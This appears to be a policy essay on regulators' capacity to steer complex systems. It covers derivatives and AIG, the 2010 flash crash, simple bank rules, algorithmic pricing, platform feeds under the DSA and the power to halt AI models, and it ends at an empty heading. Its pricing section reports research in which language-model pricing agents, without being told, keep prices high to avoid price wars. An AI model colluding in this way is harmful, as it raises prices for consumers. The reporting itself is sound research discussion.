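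Officials could watch the market for over-the-counter derivatives grow, but official surveys did not show who owed what to whom. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, surveyed the largest dealers twice a year. Its total for these contracts grew more than ninefold, from $72 trillion in June 1998 to $684 trillion in June 2008. These are notional amounts, the sums on which the contracts calculate payments, and they greatly overstate what anybody could lose. Replacing every contract at market prices in June 2008 would have cost about $20 trillion, and the exposure was about $4 trillion after subtracting debts that cancelled one another out.

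### AIG and its supervisor

The insurance group AIG had sold credit default swaps, derivatives in which the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower fails to pay. Its unit AIG Financial Products had guaranteed roughly $500 billion of debt this way, including about $78 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if those securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. Suppose a firm guarantees $10 billion of bonds for $12 million a year. If the bonds' market price falls by 20%, the firm may have to hand over $2 billion in collateral at once, even though no borrower has defaulted.

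The federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the whole AIG group because AIG owned a small savings bank. Its former director, John Reich, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liabilities on these swaps were. On 16 September, a day after rating agencies downgraded AIG, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company. The government was now in effect insuring a market it had declined to supervise. Its total commitment peaked at about $182 billion, and taxpayers eventually made a profit.

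Neither speed nor complexity forced these failures. The swaps ran for years, and AIG's trading partners began demanding collateral more than a year before the rescue. The CFTC had wanted to examine the swaps market but lost the authority to act on what it found. The Office of Thrift Supervision had authority over AIG's parent company but made little use of it where it mattered. In the terms Chin and colleagues apply to Ashby's law, Congress reduced the regulators' intrinsic variety (what they were able to do), while the thrift office had low effective variety (what it would actually do). We cannot know whether the CFTC would have caught the problem at AIG. Credit default swaps were still a small market in 1998, and the thrift office's record suggests that legal authority alone would not have been enough.

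After the rescue, the leaders of the G20 countries agreed in September 2009 that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to central databases and put standard contracts through clearing houses. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC and the SEC the authority that Congress had withheld ten years earlier. US dealers began reporting swaps at the end of 2012, and the first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, almost fifteen years after the CFTC's question.

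A clearing house stands between the two sides of a contract and collects collateral from both every day. A seller in AIG's position would have had to put up money from the start, which would probably have stopped it from selling so much. Clearing also gives regulators a few large institutions to watch instead of many interlinked private debts. But the failure of a clearing house would be a kind of disaster that the old market could not produce.

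Reporting did not immediately let regulators see the market, either. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said staff could not find the "London Whale" in the new data. The London Whale was a credit derivatives position large enough for rival traders to notice, and JPMorgan had lost more than $6 billion on it the year before.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investors in US markets were nervous about European debt all day on 6 May 2010. The most important market that afternoon was the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically in Chicago. Unfilled buy orders for it had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed then set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect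 itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

The timeline draws on the joint SEC-CFTC investigation, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, and on Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016).

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The price of the E-mini begins to fall steeply, losing nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
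| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:46–2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier level, and most shares are trading normally |

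Waddell & Reed's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next would be 9,000. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, its target would rise to 18,000, even though no new buyers had appeared. Something close to this happened in the fourteen seconds before the pause, when high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than they started with.

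These traders were unlikely to absorb the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the sixteen busiest accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little overnight. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The sixteen accounts followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and prices fell further. An earlier draft, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse.

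The last part of the fall was the fastest. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the Chicago exchange, told the Senate that the E-mini index future dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price outside a preset range. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new price through an auction, as it does every morning, and the E-mini gained more than 40 points in three minutes.

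Shares had no such pause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but orders could go to exchanges that did not. While the futures contract recovered, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* notes that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. A precaution on one exchange had sent the selling to another, which is the weakness of overlapping authorities with different rules.

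### Five months to explain half an hour

The SEC and CFTC published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash and full findings on 1 October, almost five months after it (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). Their staff had to assemble records of 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The investigators blamed the large sale and the nervous market, and CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit."

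In 2015 the government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the next year, but his plea did not settle what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues had found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the large sale and the state of the market were enough to explain the crash.

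They also questioned whether the pause alone caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so programs may have been acting on old prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system labelled the trades as late, and the recovery began straight afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, because of the pause, or both. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it matters when deciding whether to copy the pause elsewhere. CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, credited the pause with the recovery and urged regulators to require similar ones in every market.

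### What trading halts can do

The most effective intervention on 6 May took five seconds because people had written the rule years earlier. Regulators also had a market-wide halt, but it would have started only if the Dow Jones index had fallen by 10%, and the fall stopped just short of that. So in June 2010 they extended the method that had worked and began to halt any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

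Price limits replaced those halts from 2013. They block trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have fallen from $40 to a cent in three minutes. In Ashby's terms, the rule is a simple response that works against many different disturbances, including ones nobody has diagnosed.

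Trading halts can do harm when many happen at once. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When trading stops in a fund or in the shares it holds, traders find it harder to tell what the fund is worth. Halts help most when willing buyers need time to arrive, and do little to stop a fall caused by bad news. On 16 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell far enough at the opening to trigger a fifteen-minute halt across the whole market, and still ended the day down 12%.

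The other remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, the single record of trades that took fourteen years to complete. The delay was less about technology than about who would build it and pay for it. The SEC left both to the exchanges, which compete with one another and had to agree on a plan. They missed the first reporting deadline in 2017 and replaced their contractor in 2019, while brokers fought over their share of the cost and the safety of their customers' data. In 2010 Daly wrote in *The Telltale Trade* that regulators could do little to prevent flash crashes beyond the new halts and the planned audit trail. The halts arrived within weeks, but regulators went more than a decade without the audit trail, which would have made the next crash easier to explain.

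Other rules took about as long. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), the SEC's chair announced plans in June 2014 to make unregistered high-frequency trading firms register. The agency didn't adopt a rule for this until 2023.

### Simple rules for complicated banks

A regulator that falls behind usually writes more rules. Haldane and Madouros (2012), who worked at the Bank of England, argue in *The dog and the frisbee* that this can make matters worse. A dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. They thought bank supervisors should look for similarly simple rules. Supervisors had instead been making their rules more complex, most of all in the Basel accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses.

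| Rules | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Glass–Steagall Act (US) | 1933 | 37 |
| Basel I | 1988 | 30 |
| Basel II | 2004 | 347 |
| Basel III | 2010 | 616 |
| Dodd–Frank Act (US) | 2010 | 848 |

The rules grew more complex than their page counts suggest. Basel I had five risk categories, and a banker could work out the required capital with pen and paper. Basel II encouraged banks to use their own models, and a large bank's models could contain several million estimated numbers. As the rulebook grew, Britain went from one regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 to one for every 300 in 2011. According to the speech, none of these regulators predicted the crisis.

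Haldane and Madouros compared two measures of a bank's strength. The leverage ratio is the bank's capital divided by all its assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets for less. A bank with $5 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 5%. If its models give the assets an average weight of 25%, they count as $25 billion and the risk-weighted ratio is 20%. If the bank revises its models and the average weight drops to 20%, the risk-weighted ratio rises to 25%, although the bank is no safer.

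The test covered about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the leverage ratios of failed banks were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. An even simpler measure, the stock market value of a bank's shares relative to its assets, explained about ten times as much as the risk-weighted Basel ratio.

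The result reversed for about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed: the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. This may be because small banks are simple enough for detailed rules to work. Another possible explanation is that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. That requirement does not penalise riskier assets, so it may have encouraged some banks to buy them.

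To tell these explanations apart, Haldane and Madouros tried to predict the small banks' failures from five indicators or just one. They fitted each model to a random sample of banks, tested it on others, and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than any single indicator, and even worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and government debt a bank held. When a complicated model is fitted to few cases, coincidences in the sample distort its predictions. Regulators nearly always have few cases to work with because financial crises are rare.

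### What the critics made of it

People took very different lessons from the speech. Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that the *Wall Street Journal* read it as an argument against hiring more examiners, while an economics blog read it as an argument for breaking up the largest banks. Rehm thought both had misunderstood it.

The most serious objection is that a measure may stop predicting failure once it becomes the rule. Most large banks outside the United States had no leverage limit before 2008, so they had no reason to adapt to one. Under a binding limit, a bank could have replaced government bonds with speculative loans without changing its ratio. The results for small US banks may show this kind of adaptation. The 37 failures also came from a single crisis, in which many banks had made the same mistake.

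The Basel Committee, which writes the standards, adopted part of the argument. Basel III includes a minimum leverage ratio alongside the risk-weighted one, and a 2017 revision limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital. The measures cover each other's weaknesses but make the rulebook longer. Later work at the Bank of England also moved away from relying on a single number. According to GlobalCapital's *When regulators admit they cannot know*, it found that four simple measures, two of them about how banks fund themselves, predicted failure better than the modelled rules did.

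Britain has since written a simpler rulebook for small banks, called Strong and Simple. It reduces their compliance costs, but for spotting trouble, simpler rules would make more sense for the largest banks, where the simple measure worked best.

The speech is evidence against the popular view that overseers must match the complexity of what they oversee, but not against Ashby's theorem, which already allows for buffers such as capital. The theorem also helps explain why millions of estimated numbers did so little good. A risk weight fitted to noise varies for reasons unrelated to the danger, so it adds nothing to a regulator's control. If the bank chose the weight, then the bank, rather than the regulator, controlled how it varied.

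Simple rules would not have dealt with everything that went wrong, however, and someone would still have needed to know how firms were connected. A leverage limit for banks would not have covered AIG, and no amount of capital at Waddell & Reed would have kept its program from selling into a market with almost no buyers.

### What regulators found about AI in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading or to decide on loans and insurance (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Firms considered such systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee expected the danger to grow, perhaps rapidly, as the technology improved. A firm that deploys a trading agent keeps the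 profit but bears only part of the cost if many such agents make prices swing more sharply.

A survey that Euronext cites found that 52% of finance firms already use AI agents. The two findings are compatible because trading firms mostly give agents lower-risk work such as research, as Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden explained in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*.

A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations. It is studying, with the German central bank and the BIS, which features of AI agents make them herd, that is, buy or sell together. The Bank has raised its questions early, as the CFTC did in 1998, but unlike the CFTC it has so far kept its power to act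 on the answers.

Financial authorities currently worry more about AI-assisted cyberattacks than about AI in trading. In an August letter, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis, called the risk of such attacks the "most immediate concern" (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). The letter also warned of a disorderly fall in markets (Bailey, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). The Bank of England's July report raised similar concerns and named investors' heavy bets on AI companies as a second danger (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*).

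Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published twelve sound practices in October for financial institutions that use AI. Because the guidance is for individual firms, it offers less protection against another crash like that of 6 May 2010, when the trouble lay in how firms' trading programs interacted.

Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does, and raises the possibility of circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The experience of 2010 suggests that such a rule could work within seconds if regulators wrote it in advance and applied it to every exchange. But the E-mini recovered because enough traders decided during a five-second pause that the price was too low. If most of them had been using the same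 few models, they might still have wanted to sell after the pause.

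## Competition and media regulators facing pricing algorithms and online feeds

Competition and media regulators rarely get a signal as clear as the sudden fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010. A high rent looks the same whether the cause is a housing shortage or software that landlords share, and no two users of a video app see the same feed. Authorities in Europe and the United States have made more progress regulating what companies do, such as which data they share, than how their software affects people.

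### How prices can rise without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each can charge a high or a low price, with these daily profits:

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | €100 each | A €30, B €130 |
| A charges the low price | A €130, B €30 | €60 each |

If A and B competed for only one day, each would choose the low price, because it earns more whatever the other does. But they compete every day. If A cuts its price and B responds by charging the low price for the next three days, A earns €130 on the first day and at most €60 on each of the next three, or at most €310 in total. A would have earned €400 by keeping its price high. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high in this way without agreeing to.

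A program can learn to do the same from its profits alone. Q-learning, a simple learning method, uses a table with a row for each combination of prices the stations charged last time and a column for each price the program could charge now. Each cell contains an estimate, Q, of the present and future profit from that choice. After each round the program updates the cell it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next row)

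Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight of the next round's profit relative to this one's. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, and the program's estimates for a price cut and a high price are both 2,000. It cuts its price and earns 130. Its rival tends to retaliate, so the best estimate in the next row is only 1,900. The new estimate for a cut is 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × (130 + 0.95 × 1,900) = 1,993.5. The high price now has the higher estimate, so the program will usually choose it next time.

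In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. With two firms, profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and with four firms they still ended up 56% of the way. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price once, the other cut its price too, and both gradually went back to high prices.

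The pricing programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At eighteen price changes a day, the recent average for German filling stations, 500,000 rounds would take about 76 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but real competitors might behave differently from simulated ones. Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that high prices can also result when programs stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting competitors is profitable. Better software might lower prices in that case, so the right remedy depends on why prices are high.

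### Evidence from petrol stations and language models

German filling stations must report every price change, which has allowed economists to study a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined the period after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No register showed which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Because a station might have adopted the software in response to changes in its local market, they used adoption by other stations of the same brand as a sign that head office had made the decision.

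Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted pricing software and had competitors, but did not rise at adopting stations without competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. However, the adoption dates are inferred, and a chain that bought the software may have made other changes at the same time.

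Language models need far fewer rounds than Calvano and colleagues' algorithms to reach prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in a similar simulated market. Nobody told the agents to collude, yet their prices were above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small differences in the instructions had large effects on prices. Agents told to avoid actions that would undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more. The agents' written plans showed that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. The August 2026 version of the study extends the results to auctions.

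*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) considers language models plausible candidates for setting real prices. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments have used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Public data is also scarce because companies have only recently begun using language models for pricing. Better data may come soon, since Anthropic has already published a blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents (cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026).

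### What competition law can reach

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law requires an agreement or some other form of coordination between companies. A fuel station owner who matches the price across the road breaks neither law. Investigators who suspect a cartel look for emails, meetings or exchanges of confidential data, but they would find none in Calvano and colleagues' market. Reading the instructions that Fish and colleagues gave their agents would not help much either, because a company can have ordinary reasons for asking an agent to protect its long-run profits.

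The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm, whether or not companies had agreed to collude. An authority could feed a company's program invented data, such as a sudden price cut by a rival, and see whether it retaliated. This is close to the test that Calvano and colleagues ran. If the program uses a language model, the result might apply only to the version and instructions tested, and the company could change either the next day. Lowering a price in response to a rival's cut may also be innocent.

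Since 2023, Germany's Bundeskartellamt has been able to impose remedies on a market where competition is persistently failing, without proving that any company broke the law. It must first complete an inquiry into the sector, so this power suits lasting problems better than sudden price rises. The authority can see every price at the pump, but it would still need evidence about what drives those prices to choose a remedy that works.

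### RealPage and the price of rent

The best-known American case against pricing software involved conduct closer to a traditional cartel. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The complaint alleged that the software relied on confidential data shared by competing landlords and that some of its features limited rent decreases, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage also hosted meetings where competing property managers exchanged sensitive information.

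ProPublica drew attention to RealPage's rent-setting software in October 2022. The Department of Justice and eight states sued the company in August 2024. That December, White House economists estimated that pricing algorithms were costing tenants in affected apartments an average of $70 a month. The federal government and RealPage announced a settlement on 24 November 2025, about three years after the first reports.

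Under the settlement, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, and to stop collecting such data through surveys, ProPublica reported. It may still train its models on confidential data that is at least a year old. The U.S. Department of Justice also required it to accept a court-appointed monitor and help with the case against the landlords. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025) of the Associated Press.

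In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a judgment against one of the landlords in the case. It defines the forbidden information as data about particular properties that someone could reasonably use to work out rents, supply or demand. A monitor can check compliance by tracing which data enter the software. But the rule does not require rents to fall, and landlords can still follow one another's advertised prices.

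Critics and landlords' lawyers drew similar conclusions. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement gave a "green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin's *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. Both may understate the value of the ban on sharing current data, since the ban removes the feature that most resembled a cartel, although it does nothing about programs that learn from public prices.

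State legislators have gone further. New York passed a law in October 2025 that prohibits landlords from using software that combines data from several property owners to recommend rents, even if the data are public. RealPage sued to block the law on free-speech grounds. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing a business into following the algorithm's recommendations. It also lets plaintiffs bring a case without first presenting facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

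California's law still applies only when at least two businesses use the same algorithm. It would not cover two petrol stations that each train their own software and arrive at high prices separately. It is less clear how the law applies if both stations rent the same language model and give it different instructions. They would share a supplier and perhaps the model's tendencies, but no pricing service would combine their data.

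### How a feed chooses what people see

A ranking system determines which of thousands of posts a person sees first. It typically predicts how likely the person is to like, comment on or finish each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while another has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If the company counts a comment as ten likes, the second post ranks higher, with a score of 0.54 to the first post's 0.20. If it counts them equally, the first ranks higher, with 0.11 to 0.09. The company can therefore change what millions of people see by changing one weight, without adding or removing any posts.

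The person's reactions then shape the next predictions. The more someone interacts with a type of video on TikTok, the more of it the app's "For You" feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. A run of videos about sadness or body image can harm viewers even if each video follows the rules.

Outsiders struggle to measure such harm because only the company has full records of who saw what. Even with those records, it would be hard to tell whether the feed caused the harm, since people who already feel low may choose sadder videos. The most reliable method is to randomly assign people to different feeds. Companies run many such experiments for their own purposes, but independent researchers seldom get to design one.

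Meta allowed academics to run an experiment during the 2020 US election with about 23,000 consenting Facebook users. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that these users spent much less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly differed from those of the other users.

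Researchers ran two later studies of X without the company's help. X lets its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could assign people to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several current issues. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the activists they had found through the ranked feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 people during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days made users feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

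The EU already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, such as a chronological one. But a chronological feed may show users more unreliable content, and the X experiment suggests that switching to one may not undo the effects of the ranked feed. Reordering particular kinds of post worked better in Piccardi and colleagues' study, but a government that required this would have to decide which political posts count as hostile.

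### The Digital Services Act in practice

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the European Commission direct authority over platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month (EU Law Analysis, 2026). These companies must assess each year the risks their services create, including those from the design of their feeds, and take effective measures against them. The companies pay independent auditors to check their compliance. The second round of audits covered 23 services, according to the magazine Compact.

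TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows that a company can complete such a report without measuring the harm. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok tries to avoid recommending long runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report does not specify how much repetition TikTok allows. It rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. But the limit on repetition concerns videos that break no rule, so the number of removals does not show whether users still get long runs of similar videos. The report also gives the number of people who use TikTok's safety tools, but no figures on whether the tools help.

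Researchers could supply some of the missing evidence, and the DSA entitles them to data. The Commission found that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews and blocked independent collection of public data (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). These failures accounted for €40 million of X's €120 million fine (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). The law firm Slaughter and May reports preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had also put up barriers. A separate scheme gives vetted researchers access to data that is not public, but the Commission did not meet the platforms to help launch the first requests until May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

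The table shows how long the main cases took from the opening of formal proceedings. Most of the dates come from the European Commission's enforcement list.

| Case | Opened | Result by early December 2026 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Temu, risk of illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |
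| X, blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| AliExpress, risk of illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 so far |
| TikTok, effects of the "For You" feed | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | 33 so far |

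The fastest case concerned a single feature, TikTok Lite's reward programme. On 22 April 2024 the European Commission announced that it intended to impose emergency measures on the programme, and TikTok suspended it within two days. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. The Commission did not have to prove how much harm the programme had done, and TikTok could give it up without changing its main product.

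The "For You" feed is TikTok's main product. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described their findings as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based ranking. TikTok can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. In February it called earlier findings about its addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo.

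A case can continue after the regulator imposes a fine. X filed three appeals in February 2026 after the EU fined it €120 million, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. In July the European Commission accepted X's plan for fixing its advertising records and researchers' access and gave it six months to carry it out, which put the deadline more than three years after proceedings opened. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

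### Checking conduct and measuring effects

RealPage's settlement and X's fine rest on rules about conduct. To enforce such rules, an authority has to establish whether a rent program uses a competitor's confidential data, or whether a researcher who applies for public data gets it. It can do this with documents, a monitor and a few tests. It doesn't have to know what rents would have been without the software, or how X affects political opinion.

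Rules on conduct are easier to enforce than rules on effects because they cover less. Landlords can obey a ban on sharing data while their programs learn to avoid price cuts, and a platform can publish complete and accurate advertising records while its feed makes teenagers miserable. Rules on effects address those harms directly, but someone must first estimate what would have happened under a different price or feed. The company usually has the best data for that estimate and the strongest interest in the result.

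An authority can sometimes define an effect in terms it can check. Isola suggests judging TikTok's safeguards by how often and for how long users receive recommendations that are harmful because they repeat. If TikTok had to report how many users got five similar videos in a row, auditors could verify the number, and researchers could test it with their own accounts. A limit based on that number would be much easier to enforce than a duty to protect mental health. The limit would also give TikTok a reason to define "similar" narrowly, so the Commission would have to control the definition.

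The case that regulators are coping is stronger than it was a year ago. In November 2025, the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) reported that the European Commission had not yet imposed any sanctions. The Commission then fined three companies a total of €870 million in less than eight months. The campaigner Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, argues that the Commission now tests whether companies' risk assessments rest on evidence and is starting to challenge the design of their products. Temu, for example, had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

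Some companies have also agreed to change their practices. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised in October to use reliable metrics to check whether its measures reduce the sale of illegal goods, and had four months to produce an interim assessment. On 3 December Meta made legally binding commitments to simplify its tools for reporting illegal content and to give users more ways to challenge its decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

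On the same day, the Commission published evidence for the opposite case. Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn billions of views in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta had identified the risk itself, yet the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta also failed to assess properly how likely and severe the risk was, and did not look closely enough at tactics scammers used repeatedly, such as fake endorsements by public figures. If these findings stand, the control loop was weak at both sensing the problem and intervening to correct it.

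The fines show that the Commission can punish companies for poor assessments and broken duties, but not yet that it can make a feed less harmful. Nor does RealPage's settlement show that the Department of Justice can make rents fall. The number of cases authorities win is therefore weak evidence of how well they steer these systems. They could get better evidence by measuring rents or repeated recommendations before and after an order takes effect, preferably with a comparison group.

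The Commission also has to supervise new kinds of service. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. Researchers can collect public posts from X and compare what different accounts see, but a chatbot writes its answers in private conversations, so studying its effects will depend even more on data that only the company holds.

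## Whether the power to stop a system is enough to steer it

An authority that cannot see a chatbot's conversations may still be able to make the company switch the chatbot off. People who hope to steer AI from a few points of intervention often rely on this power, because using it takes little knowledge of the system and only a handful of companies run the strongest models. Critics reply that a halt is a single yes-or-no choice, with at most 1 bit of variety in Ashby's terms, and cannot give a system a new direction. Events between June and September 2026 gave both sides evidence. The US government took two leading models off the market in one evening, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, needed almost three hours to stop one of its own training runs.

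### What a switch with two settings can do

Two settings can be enough to steer a system. Many thermostats can only turn a heater on or off, yet they keep a room at the temperature the owner chooses. Engineers call this bang-bang control. It works because the thermostat controls only temperature, each setting moves the temperature in a known direction, and the heater can switch many times a day. A government deciding whether to allow an AI model is in a worse position. Switching the model off ends both the harm and the service, and switching it on again brings both back, so the government can't use either setting to get the same work with less harm.

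A halt can still lead to a better system if the authority attaches conditions to the restart. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. It lifted the order 20 months later, after Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software, and required new training for pilots. The grounding put pressure on Boeing, but investigators and engineers determined what to change by working out what was wrong with the aircraft.

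### Two Claude models withdrawn in an evening

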